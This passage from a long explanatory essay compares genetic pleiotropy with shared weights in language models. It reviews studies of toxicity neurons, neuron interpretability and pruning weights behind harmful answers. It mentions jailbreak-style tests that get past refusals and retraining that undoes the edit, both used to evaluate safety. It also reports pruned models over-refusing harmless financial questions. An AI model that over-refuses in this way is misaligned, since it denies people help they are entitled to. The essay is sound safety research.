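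More fundamentally, Fisher's model allows movement in any direction in the space of traits, but an editor can change only weights. If every available change that reduces insults also affects the detection of insults, knowing the ideal direction helps little. Zhang calls the model a toy that nobody should expect to match biological reality, and that caution applies at least as much to networks.

### The dispute over whether pleiotropy slows adaptation

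In 2000, H. Allen Orr used Fisher's model to argue that complex organisms should adapt more slowly. Their rate of adaptation should fall at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits, so an organism with twice as many traits would adapt at most half as fast. Orr called this the cost of complexity.

One objection is that most mutations affect only a few traits, and complexity slows adaptation less if mutations are confined to separate modules. Another is that Orr assumed a mutation's total effect stays the same however many traits it affects, so each trait changes less as the number grows. Zhang reviews data that contradict this. Suppose the total effect is proportional to nᵇ, where n is now the number of traits the mutation affects. Orr's assumption is then b = 0, and a constant effect per trait is b = 0.5. Estimates of b are about 0.60 for the shape of yeast cells and 0.72 for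 traits of the plant *Arabidopsis*. Both exceed 0.5, so more pleiotropic mutations have larger effects even on each single trait. When b is above 0.5, Orr's approach implies that adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of pleiotropy.

Experiments fit that picture fairly well. For *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation*, Lai, Hsu and colleagues (2025) kept ten populations of fruit flies in a hot environment for more than 100 generations. Among 1,775 genes whose activity changed in the same direction in at least three populations, the more pleiotropic ones tended to change more consistently across all ten. The correlation was 0.26 or 0.11, depending on how they estimated pleiotropy. But genes that didn't respond were even more pleiotropic, so a high degree of pleiotropy may limit a gene's response. In humans and mice, Barbitoff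 and colleagues found that selection removes harmful variants of highly pleiotropic genes especially strongly, and that these genes carry more signs of recent beneficial change.

Both findings make sense if the outcome depends on whether a gene's effects align. Lai and colleagues suggest that several traits useful in the heat may depend on the same genes, so one change improves them all. *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight* (Couce, 2024) discusses a similar possibility for genetic regulation, in which a mutation that helps in one environment also helps in others that tend to occur with it.

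Sharing can therefore sometimes help a developer who edits a language model. If the same weights contribute to insults, threats and slurs, one edit may reduce all three.

### How much a real model shares

This mathematics does not determine how much sharing a particular model has. Cosines of 0.03 and 0.3 between two features are equally compatible with superposition, but deleting one feature removes 0.09 percent of the other's signal in the first case and 9 percent in the second. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear which of their findings would apply to real networks.

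Curvature is measurable in principle, but for a model with eight billion weights the matrix H has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Springer and colleagues, for example, treated each block of weights separately, compressed it to 4,096 numbers and estimated the curvature from 100 safe answers. Every task has its own curvature matrix, so their estimate applies only to the answers they chose.

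## Inspection: what single neurons and weights respond to

Anyone with a model's weights can record what every neuron does on any text, which is far more than biologists can do with a cell. To describe a single neuron, researchers use these records to find the passages that activate it most, work out which words it makes more likely, and sum up its role in a sentence or two. The method has improved a great deal since 2023, and researchers now disagree about how many neurons have more than one role.

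### How to read a neuron

Information passes between the layers of a language model through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, the list has 1,024 numbers for each token, and each of the 24 layers has 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has input weights **k**, which determine what it responds to, and output weights **v**, which determine what it adds to the stream. If **x** is the stream when it reaches the neuron, the neuron's activation is

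m = f(**k**·**x**)

and it adds m × **v**.

To study the input side, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where m is largest. To study the output side, they compare **v** with **t**, the list of numbers the model uses to score a particular token as the next one. The neuron directly adds m × (**t**·**v**) to that token's score. If **t**·**v** is 0.5 and m is 2, the score rises by 1, which makes the token about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token whose score the neuron doesn't change. If m is negative, the neuron makes the token less likely.

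Ranking all tokens by **t**·**v** gives a list of the words a neuron promotes. The list depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input and doesn't show how often the neuron is active. It also leaves out indirect effects, since **v** also feeds into neurons in later layers, where it may serve a different purpose.

### Toxicity vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used word lists of this kind to look for toxicity in GPT-2 medium. They began with 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic and trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction in the residual stream. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 neurons whose output weights pointed most nearly in the probe's direction.

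Many of these neurons promoted words associated with recognizable kinds of abuse. One neuron's list was mostly swear words, and another's was sexual. A third list included "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a fourth included "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable". The fourth neuron would also help predict the text of a newspaper editorial about a corrupt mayor, so its word list alone doesn't show that it is a neuron for abuse.

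To check that the vectors mattered, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one of them from the residual stream at the last layer while the model was writing. With the swear-word vector, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provoking prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, and the model continued "Holy" with "Cow!" instead of an expletive. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.07. The result is good evidence that the direction matters for toxic text. It is weaker evidence about the neuron, because the subtraction applied to every token, whether or not the neuron was active.

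The same researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization, an alignment method that takes pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used 24,576 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, yet the weights barely changed. Each part of the trained network, including the output weights of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons had together shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. Because the toxic neurons' output weights barely changed, their word lists would look the same before and after training, although the model behaved very differently.

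*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee coauthored, found that this account explained only a small part of what training had done. Yang and colleagues took four pretrained models that had not had preference training, picked the 256 neurons in each that pointed most strongly toward toxicity, and changed only those neurons, setting their activations to the average values they had after preference training. If quieting the toxic neurons were the main effect of training, this should have produced most of the improvement.

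| Model | Toxicity before | With 256 neurons changed | After full training | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |

Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of them pushed less toward toxicity after training, and the rest pushed slightly more. When Yang and colleagues copied the trained activations of the neurons that had shifted in the helpful direction, they reproduced the whole reduction in GPT-2 and Mistral and at least 85 percent of it in the other two models. Many of these neurons had output weights pointing away from toxicity, so a search for neurons that promote toxic words would have missed them. In genetic terms, the reduction was highly polygenic,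 and the neurons that looked most like "toxicity neurons" contributed little to it.

### Finding toxicity without running the model

The GPT-2 search still needed labeled comments and a probe. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to do without either in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* They averaged the vectors that a model uses for 24 toxic tokens and looked for the neurons whose weights were most similar to that average, which requires no input text.

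In models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, setting the closest 1 percent of output vectors to zero reduced the share of toxic continuations by more than 35 percent, while removing the same number at random made no difference. But the edit also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, severely so in the larger one. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.2 to 15.1 in the smaller model, an increase of 0.3 in the loss, and from 8.6 to 64.1 in the larger model, an increase of 2.0. The researchers suggest that the larger model may pack broad concepts together more densely, or that an average of 24 words is too crude a description of toxicity for it.

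Neurons whose *input* weights resembled the toxic words looked just as relevant as the others, but removing those weights had no significant effect on toxicity. The search method can work on input weights. When the team searched them for "CEO" and removed the closest 2 percent in the larger model, its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell to 7 percent, while its accuracy on national capitals stayed at 100 percent. Perhaps the neurons with toxic-looking input weights help the model recognize toxic text but contribute little to writing it.

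### Large connections that do nothing

Word lists can also mislead because of interference between weights, as with the unhelpful connection from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model described in the previous section. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* proposes two measurements to detect such cases. A connection's *effectiveness* is how much removing it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Its *helpfulness* is how much removing it raises the loss on average, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

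The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Those all led to plausible endings in capital letters, starting with "T" and "E".

A feature's largest connections are sometimes the ones that matter. A feature that responded to Chinese text had its strongest connections to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters, and these connections helped the model. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest connections to Arabic script. Another feature was active on line breaks, and the token's position in the text barely affected it, even though its largest incoming connections came from position. Position reached the feature by two routes whose contributions added up to a nearly constant amount. Anyone reading the weights would have guessed that the feature kept track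 of position.

Both measurements depend on the text used to calculate them. The tiny model's developers estimated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens. They needed a lot of data to tell whether a connection was helpful overall, because a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

### The dispute over mixed neurons

For several years, most researchers thought single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be worth describing. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* argues that neurons are a poor basis for understanding AlexNet, another early classifier. Researchers usually attributed these mixed responses to superposition, so they turned to dictionaries of features learned by training a second model, often a sparse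 autoencoder.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether the second model is necessary. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". Then they ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to that preference, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. A set of neurons is *faithful* if most of the preference survives:

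faithfulness = (preference with only the set intact − preference with every neuron averaged) / (preference in the full model − preference with every neuron averaged)

Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, and replacing every neuron's activation with its average reduces this preference to 0. If the preference is 3.8 when only the neurons outside the chosen set are averaged, the set's faithfulness is 0.95. Researchers also average only the neurons in the chosen set to check that the preference disappears.

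About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to come close to passing both tests perfectly. The same job took about as many learned features. Learned features did better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons measured the multi-layer perceptron's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are mixed. Measuring the neurons' activations before that step made the sets about 100 times smaller.

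This is strong evidence that a few neurons can account for a simple grammatical behavior. Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons one behavior depends on, which corresponds to polygenicity. Their result doesn't show whether those neurons also affect other behaviors, which would be pleiotropy.

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) addressed pleiotropy more directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples of mixed neurons, which the essay describes as misread. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

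Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. In an image classifier with less capacity, neurons came to respond to broader categories, but not arbitrary ones, so one neuron covered many kinds of car.

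According to the essay, the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Geneticists face the same problem when deciding whether two measurements count as one trait. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look easier to edit than they are. A neuron with one job on its positive side and another on its negative side counts as two clean poles, but deleting the neuron removes both jobs.

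*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes more of the method. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are divided into many groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers traced which earlier components activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes", or distinct uses. Most neurons had one mode or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were truly mixed.

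They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, but this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with ones guessed from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could at best have undone. The descriptions therefore captured about three quarters of what the neurons did when strongly active.

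Tigges and colleagues also found that zeroing the weakest 92 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

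These counts bear on pleiotropy, although they don't test the claim about one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately. If the largest Gemma model has to keep 21.5 percent of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on about one token in five. Some neurons kept on many tokens may raise that average, but it would be much lower if nearly every neuron were as specialized as the *Titanic* neuron. The mixture-of-experts model was sparser, needing 12 percent of its active neurons once inneratom-ai included an expert that processes every token.

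### What a neuron contributes

Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what it adds, using the J-lens, which is based on how strongly changes in the middle of the network affect its later output. The J-lens averages these rates of change over many positions in text, so unlike a simple word list it takes some account of the layers in between. The average is imperfect because some positions add a lot of noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

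In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Tests that moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another showed that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

Their best example is a neuron in the 28th layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. Judged by its output, the neuron has a single function, even though its inputs look unrelated.

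### Splitting weights instead of neurons

All of these studies take the neuron as the unit, but weights may divide up along other lines. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find those lines by rewriting each table of weights in a network as a sum of very simple tables. Each simple table comes from multiplying two lists of numbers together. It detects one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. With two inputs and two outputs, a table of four weights might split like this:

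| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose piece 1 matters only for insults and piece 2 only for French. Each of the four weights then contributes to both behaviors, and setting any of them to zero damages both. But subtracting all of piece 1 would remove the insults and leave the French untouched. If real networks are like this, individual weights are pleiotropic mainly because they are the wrong unit to analyze.

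There are endless ways to split a table into such pieces, so the method needs rules for choosing among them. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any given input. The pieces that don't matter must also be removable in any combination without changing the model's output. If one piece raises a word's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as important. During training, a program searches for the combination of removals that would change the output most.

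Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. Most of the pieces had recognizable roles, including some in the attention components, where a single piece could span several units that researchers usually study separately. As a proof of concept, they used the pieces to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emoticons. The model is less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has yet shown that the weights behind harmful answers can be separated as neatly as those behind emoticons. The researchers also chose the penalties that make the pieces simple and rarely used, and they aren't confident they chose the best ones.

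### One job, many effects

A neuron with one job can still be highly pleiotropic, because the number of effects it has depends on how much of the rest of the network uses its output. Deleting the "John" neuron might make the model worse at both computer security and the New Testament, and perhaps at anything else that involves a John. Similarly, the yeast gene *HIS7* has one chemical activity that serves two purposes.

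The same goes for a neuron that represents only contempt. Later layers could use it to write an insult, to recognize one, or to give a villain convincing dialogue. Yet a short, accurate description of the neuron would make it seem like an excellent target for deletion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found neurons that detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. These neurons are useful for monitoring, but deleting them might mostly make the model worse at detecting harm.

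### Typical use and what would fail

Inspection also can't show what would go wrong if a neuron were removed. Other neurons may do the same thing, in which case removing the neuron hardly changes the model, however clear its role looked. A neuron that is nearly always slightly active would look unremarkable in a list of its top passages, but later layers may have come to depend on that steady contribution during training. If so, removing the neuron would affect almost everything the model does.

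A small increase in average loss can also hide a large increase on a few tokens. Suppose that ignoring a neuron's weak activations raises the average loss by 0.001. If the whole increase falls on one token in 10,000, the loss on each of those tokens rises by 10, and the model can barely predict them. Descriptions based on the strongest activations would miss this, and so would a test of overall loss.

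Rare uses are a related problem. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. Someone who read the twenty passages that activate it most would probably call it a Colorado neuron, and would be right nearly all the time. A developer who deleted it on that basis might also impair the model's handling of tornadoes, and might not notice until someone asked about them.

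## Removal experiments: which weights harmful answers depend on

Inspecting part of a network can suggest what it does, but researchers have to remove the part to find out what depends on it. Neuroscientists call this a lesion study, after the injuries that long supplied much of the evidence about what different parts of the brain do. Lesions in a network are far more precise than injuries, but the results are still easy to misread.

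### What a lesion can show

If a pruned language model starts refusing harmless requests, the missing weights need not have had the function of preventing refusals. The psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar point about radios in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006. A radio may start to howl when someone removes a part, but that doesn't mean the part was a "suppressor for howling". Without the part, the radio is a different machine, and the remaining parts work differently. Gregory thought many neurologists made the mistake of inferring what a lost part of the brain did from the new symptom a patient developed without it.

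Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion experiments on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari game console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked each time whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games, and a researcher might call those whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

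Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading". A transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding binary digits, and has no special connection with any game. One game happened to depend on that transistor while starting up, and the other two didn't. If they had tested a fourth game, some of the Donkey Kong transistors would probably have mattered for it too. Likewise, if a study finds weights that only harmful answers depend on, it has shown only that the other behaviors it tested don't depend on them.

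A lesion tests whether a part is necessary, meaning that the behavior fails without it. A part is sufficient if it can produce the behavior without the others. A car's battery, for example, is necessary for starting the car but not sufficient. Researchers also call a part "sufficient" in a weaker sense if activating it produces the behavior in a situation where the behavior wouldn't normally occur.

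Deleting weights can impair one ability and spare another even if the weights aren't specific to the impaired ability. Suppose deleting some weights lowers a model's arithmetic score from 90 to 40 percent and leaves its spelling score at 95 percent. The weights may be specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may be so fragile that almost any damage affects it first. If deleting a different set of weights ruins spelling and spares arithmetic, fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

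Lesions can also miss parts that matter, as in the earlier example where either of two weights was enough to produce an insult. Some parts do very little until another part fails, then take over its function, which network researchers call self-repair. When a part has a backup, removing only one of the two can therefore make the removed one look unnecessary.

### How Orgad and colleagues chose the weights

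Orgad and colleagues looked for weights whose removal would make harmful answers much less likely without affecting much else. They worked with the chat versions of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each model they assembled 412 harmful requests, together with harmful answers that the model itself had written after they got past its refusals. The loss L then measures how unlikely the model finds such an answer, given the request. Each weight w gets the score

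score = w × ∂L/∂w

Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by about −w × ∂L/∂w, the negative of the score. If w is 0.5 and ∂L/∂w is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. This makes the harmful answer less likely, so the weight is a candidate for removal. If ∂L/∂w is +0.2 instead, deleting the weight makes the harmful answer more likely. Earlier pruning work ignored the sign, so it mixed weights that promote a behavior with weights that suppress it.

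A single gradient calculation is enough to score every weight, but the score leaves out curvature and interactions between deletions.

The researchers then calculated scores for 412 ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset called Alpaca, leaving out prompts related to safety. This time they ignored the sign, because they wanted to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary answers, whatever its direction. They removed the highest-ranked weights for harmful answers, except those that also ranked high for ordinary ones:

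removed weights = (top q for harmful answers) minus (top p for ordinary answers)

They chose q and p separately for each model by trying many combinations on another 100 harmful requests. They wanted to bring an automated harmfulness score below 0.1 while keeping as much accuracy on trivia questions as possible. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and whether its answer contains specific, relevant information. This narrowed the selection to 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights.

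### How much harmful answers declined

Unedited models refuse most harmful requests, so the researchers tested all the models against attempts to get past their refusals. In one such test, on requests from the dataset used in the search, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the smaller Qwen model's from 0.17 to almost zero. Pruning also lowered accuracy on trivia questions by about four percentage points in both models and raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.04 in Llama and 0.07 in Qwen.

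A harder test used a different dataset, with requests for adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and violations of privacy, and prevented the models from refusing. Pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35, and left the smaller Qwen model at 0.13 and the larger one at 0.46. Pruning may have been less effective here because of the new requests, the loss of refusals or both. Either way, a larger share of the ability to write harmful answers survived than the easier test suggests.

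In a separate experiment, the researchers chose which weights to prune using only one kind of harmful request, such as requests for malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They removed any example that belonged to both kinds, so a request for malware that steals personal data couldn't link malware with privacy. Pruning for any one kind of harm substantially reduced all the others. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped more with one another than with a set chosen for answering trivia questions.

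These harms have little in common as subjects. Writing malware, for example, takes technical knowledge that hate speech doesn't. But alignment training teaches models to refuse all of them, so the common factor may be that they are forbidden rather than that they are harmful.

In the first of two controls on the choice of weights, the researchers removed random weights from each component of the network, matching the selected weights in number and size. Neither harmful answers nor general abilities changed noticeably, so the number and size of the removed weights can't explain the effect of removing the selected ones. But this control is weak, because hardly any single weight in a model this large matters much.

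In the other, more informative control, the researchers kept the selected weights and removed the next ones in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the selected weights did, and the difference was larger in harder tests and in the Qwen models. In Llama, removing the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction-following more. The ranking is therefore meaningful, but there is no sharp boundary at which weights stop mattering for harmful answers. One might expect such a boundary if the selected weights formed a self-contained component.

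### Producing harm and recognizing it

A model that couldn't write a threat but could still recognize one would be useful for moderating online discussions. To see whether pruning gives this result, Orgad and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful and had them explain why. Another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The figures here come from tests in which the researchers kept the models from refusing:

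| | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests labeled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labeled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Both models kept most of their ability to recognize harm but lost much more of their ability to produce it. The researchers describe recognition as largely intact. That is fair for the explanations, but flagging a third of harmless messages is too high an error rate for a moderator.

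When the models were free to refuse, they were even less useful for this purpose. After pruning, Qwen refused to explain 99 percent of the harmful requests, up from 1 percent, and refused to classify 91 percent of the requests in the other test, up from none. Llama's refusals to explain rose from half of the harmful requests to all of them. The knowledge was still in the models, but people using them normally would have had trouble accessing it.

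The evidence is strongest for a separation between producing harmful answers and refusing harmful requests. Removing the weights that harmful answers depended on increased refusals. When the researchers removed weights that refusals depended on, Qwen went from refusing all harmful requests to refusing fewer than one in five, and it could still write harmful answers. This is a double dissociation, so the first result can't be due merely to harmful answers being easy to disrupt.

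The other pairs separate less neatly. Removing the weights for explaining harm lowered Qwen's explanation score to 3.7, barely below its score of 3.9 when the weights for producing harm were removed. Removing the explanation weights also raised the model's harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51, perhaps because some of them contribute to refusal. In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove the ability to detect harm without also damaging trivia answers and the coherence of the text. Removing the weights for refusal also affected explanations. One pruned model explained fluently that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

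Any two of these four sets of weights had less than 3.3 percent of either set in common. Pruning one set could still affect the ability linked to another, so the sets must affect one another indirectly. In genetic terms this looks like mediated pleiotropy, although the experiments didn't trace the intermediate steps.

The weights that harmful answers depend on are few, but they are spread across many layers, so it would be misleading to picture them as a small module. Orgad and colleagues searched for a short run of consecutive layers where pruning would work as well as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough. For harmful answers, they had to prune half of Llama's 32 layers, and in the Qwen models even pruning the best half wasn't enough.

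### Separability during training

The developers of OLMo 3, a model with seven billion weights, released copies from successive stages of its training. Orgad and colleagues pruned each copy with many settings and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness that they could get without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy on trivia. For the later copies they repeated the test while keeping the model from refusing:

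| Last stage of training completed | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 37% | – |
| Further pretraining | 46% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – |
| Fine-tuning on sample conversations | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Separability grows at every stage in the middle column, but the last column suggests that the reason changes between stages. After fine-tuning on sample conversations, pruning seems to have worked largely by making the model refuse more, since the benefit shrank by half when the model couldn't refuse. After direct preference optimization, most of the benefit remained even when it couldn't refuse. Allowing a ten-point loss of accuracy widens this gap, with reductions of 39 percent before direct preference optimization, 94 percent after it and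 96 percent at the end.

Comparisons between other models mostly agree. Within a five-point loss, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92 percent in the chat version of Llama and by 48 percent in its pretrained version. In a chat model from Mistral that had no explicit safety training, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 12 percent when the model couldn't refuse. Size seems to matter too. The Qwen chat models showed no separation at 1.5 billion weights, separation with a substantial loss at 7 billion, and the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

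The *pretrained* Qwen models are an apparent exception, because removal reduced their harmfulness by more than 93 percent. But they already refused 40 to 48 percent of the requests, so their pretraining text probably contained examples of refusals. Across models and settings, larger reductions in harmfulness were associated with larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.66).

Alignment training is therefore a plausible cause of the separation, because penalizing harmful answers while rewarding similar ordinary ones could train the model to process them differently. But the stages of OLMo's training differed in text, length and method, and each built on the one before. Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled experiment is needed to establish what drives the change.

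The finding can be consistent with the earlier evidence that preference training reduces toxicity through small shifts across nearly all neurons, because how training changes a behavior is a separate question from what the behavior depends on afterwards. Many small changes could leave harmful answers dependent on a few weights. The studies also measured different traits, with the earlier work testing whether models continue rude sentences rather than whether they follow harmful instructions.

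### Side effects and recovery

The pruned models became more reluctant to help with harmless requests, as their lower scores on instruction-following tests had suggested. To look for side effects closer to the behavior targeted by pruning, Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2 percent of the harmless questions before pruning and 70 percent after. The smaller Qwen model refused only about 1 percent after pruning but began apologizing in 73 percent of its responses, though it usually still answered the question.

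The general tests showed little of this. Llama's trivia score fell by four percentage points, while its willingness to discuss money fell by 68. Someone who chose a pruned model by its trivia score would not have discovered the other losses until customers reported them.

The protection against harmful requests was also uneven. Across five other methods of getting past refusals, pruning reduced the harmfulness score by 32 percent to more than 99 percent, depending on the model and the method. Pruning helped Llama least on prompts that contained many examples. With the longest of these prompts, Llama's score fell from 0.43 to 0.24, while the scores of both Qwen models fell by more than 90 percent. At one intermediate length, the pruned Llama model did no better than the original.

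Finally, further training on harmful examples restored much, but not all, of what pruning had removed. Another model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, and the pruned models' answers still tended to be rated lower. Some looked like harmful answers but lacked the content. When asked to develop a tool for writing fake reviews, one retrained model only named the tool and described it in a sentence.

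This recovery suggests that pruning disrupts the use of knowledge that is still in the network. Retraining might repair the original route, strengthen backup weights or build a new route. We can't tell which from the scores before and after retraining. In each case, someone who can retrain the model can undo much of the edit's effect.

### What the result shows when shared weights are off limits

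The method excludes the weights that matter most for ordinary answers, so the weights it removes matter less for those answers, as expected. Suppose harmful answers depend on 100 weights, 90 of which are also important for ordinary text. The method removes only the other 10. If harmful answers stop, they must have depended on those 10, but the other 90 weights are still in place.

The settings for Llama suggest that something like this happened. The search started with the top 0.004 percent of weights for harmful answers, about 320,000, and protected the top 0.07 percent for ordinary answers, about 5.6 million. If 40,000 to 80,000 weights remained for removal, at least three-quarters of the candidates were also on the protected list. Two unrelated lists of these sizes would share only about 220 weights. By this measure, most of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers were pleiotropic,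 and the method found the minority that were not.

The large effect of removing this minority of weights is still significant. If harmful answers had depended only on shared weights, the leftover weights would have been useless as targets, which was largely the case in the Mistral model and the early copies of OLMo. Removal can work even when most of the machinery is shared, as long as one necessary step is not. The result resembles the edit to the *BCL11A* enhancer, which changed only one of the gene's functions.

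Orgad and colleagues also checked whether their method would make any ability look separable. They applied it to factual knowledge by removing the weights most important for answering trivia questions. As they removed more of these weights, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models. The method therefore did not separate factual knowledge from harmful answers, even though it could remove harmful answers with little loss of factual knowledge.

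The control rules out the simplest objection, but the comparison isn't quite fair. An answer needs specific information to get a high harmfulness score, so a model that has lost its facts will score lower for that reason alone. A trivia answer doesn't need whatever is peculiar to harmful answers. Grammar and limericks would probably show the same asymmetry, since a model needs grammar to write limericks but may keep its grammar after losing the ability to write them. Limericks would be a better control than trivia because they are also a narrow kind of text. If their weights were just as easy to remove, harmful answers would be separable mainly because they are narrow. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too.

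The method protected ordinary answers using a sample of 412 instructions that left out anything related to safety. The sample therefore probably contained few of the harmless tasks that most resemble harmful ones, such as explaining how a fraud works to someone who has just lost money to it. Weights that matter mainly for those tasks probably had little protection, and the refusals of financial questions are a side effect one would expect from this gap. Adding such questions to the sample would show whether the refusals can be avoided or whether the same weights serve both harmful and harmless answers.

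Gregory's objection also partly applies here. When pressed to answer harmful requests, some pruned models repeated a single letter or gave circular answers. Like the howling of a radio with a part removed, this behavior shows what the damaged network does, not what the missing weights did before. But the pruned models' answers to trivia questions remained as coherent as before, so the network did depend on those weights for harmful answers in particular, though it is less clear what they contributed.

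The weights may be better described as ones that help a model write what it has learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is closely tied to content of this kind. This description explains both the transfer from malware to hate speech and why performance on questions about investments fell. It is more informative, just as "a gene for pitch perception" is more informative than "a gene for liking Mozart".

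### How the claims narrowed

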